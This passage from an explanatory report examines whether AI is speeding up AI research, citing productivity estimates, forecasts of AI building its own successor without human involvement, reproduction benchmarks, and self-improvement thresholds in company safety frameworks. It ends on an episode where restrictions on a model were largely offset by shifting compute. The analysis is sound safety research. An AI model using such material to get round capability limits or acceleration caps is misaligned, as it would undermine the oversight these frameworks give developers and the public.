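(return to research) × (gain in research effort per unit of capability) × (gain in capability per unit of efficiency) > 1.

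They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimated the return to research, the same quantity as *r*, at about 1, and the third factor at about 6.5. The middle factor then has to be at least 1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

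The actual gain per point seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. If productivity has since risen fourfold, each point added about 9%, because 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09. A gain of 15% per point would have required productivity to rise more than ninefold.

This is the most direct evidence that the loop is not yet speeding itself up, and it would be even stronger if the poll's figures were inflated. The calculation is still rough. An average over 16 points can hide a recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues expect each new point to be worth more than the last. They also had to take the growth of software efficiency from a study that ends in 2023. They ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide their research spending,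 and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Those figures would be a much better measure of acceleration than lines of code.

### Forecasts of automated research

In *Automating AI Research*, published in May 2026, Clark estimated at least a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Clark's evidence includes progress on CORE-Bench, a test in which agents rerun the code of published papers and answer questions about the output. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Clark also cites a test in which agents fine-tune small language models. The best agents scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions that professional teams trained.

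One objection is that these tests come with a clear goal and a score. CORE-Bench also supplies the code, so a perfect result shows that agents can rerun it. *PaperBenchX* found that agents fully reproduce few results when they have to build the experiment themselves. Owen and Bye found that recent models could not invent a training method close to a good human one.

Clark accepts that AI cannot yet come up with radical new ideas, but argues that AI research rarely needs them because most progress comes from making a system larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Most of the gains in the NanoGPT speedrun came from existing techniques, which supports this. But some of the models that Owen and Bye tested struggled even with a method that was probably in their training data, so routine engineering can be an obstacle too.

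Other forecasters have been more cautious. A model that Thomas Kwa published at METR in February 2026 predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 survey on whether growth in effective compute (hardware combined with software efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among forecasters with a strong record. These questions differ from Clark's, because an AI system could build its successor entirely by itself and still take longer over each generation if *r* is below 1.

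In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI may automate AI research and that its abilities will keep growing quickly. But they expect human and organisational change, rather than AI's capabilities, to determine how fast the effects arrive. They also see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

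Their argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and schools, and weakest for AI companies, which can change their own procedures in weeks and have a strong incentive to do so. Even so, Anthropic has run into the problem they describe. Besides the delays in code review, its staff now have far more ideas and prototypes than the company can pursue. A company could remove that limit by letting AI decide which ideas to pursue, but there is the least evidence for AI's ability to do this.

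### Thresholds in safety frameworks

AI companies' safety frameworks set capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it can fully automate AI research, or if it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. Anthropic's estimate of the uplift needed to double the pace of progress is a similar measure.

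Reproduction tests can only partly inform such judgements. OpenAI used PaperBench for this purpose in 2025 but had dropped it by July 2026. Anthropic calls the ability to reproduce research a prerequisite for doing original research. If that is right, a low score is good evidence that a model cannot automate research, but a high score does not show that it can. The thresholds concern how much a model helps or how fast the company advances, and a model can implement papers very well without much effect on either. CORE-Bench is now too easy even to rule models out.

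Measuring the pace directly, however, reveals an acceleration only after it has started. Eth and Davidson therefore proposed testing how much a model could contribute to AI research, both before a company trains a new system and before it releases one. They also want companies to report their software progress to outsiders and to agree in advance on a rate of acceleration that they will not exceed without suitable precautions.

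An episode at OpenAI in August 2026 suggests that such a limit would have to cover all of a company's research. After early signs that its Astra model might have reached the framework's Critical level for hacking, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run it. In the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers moved most of that capacity to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop.
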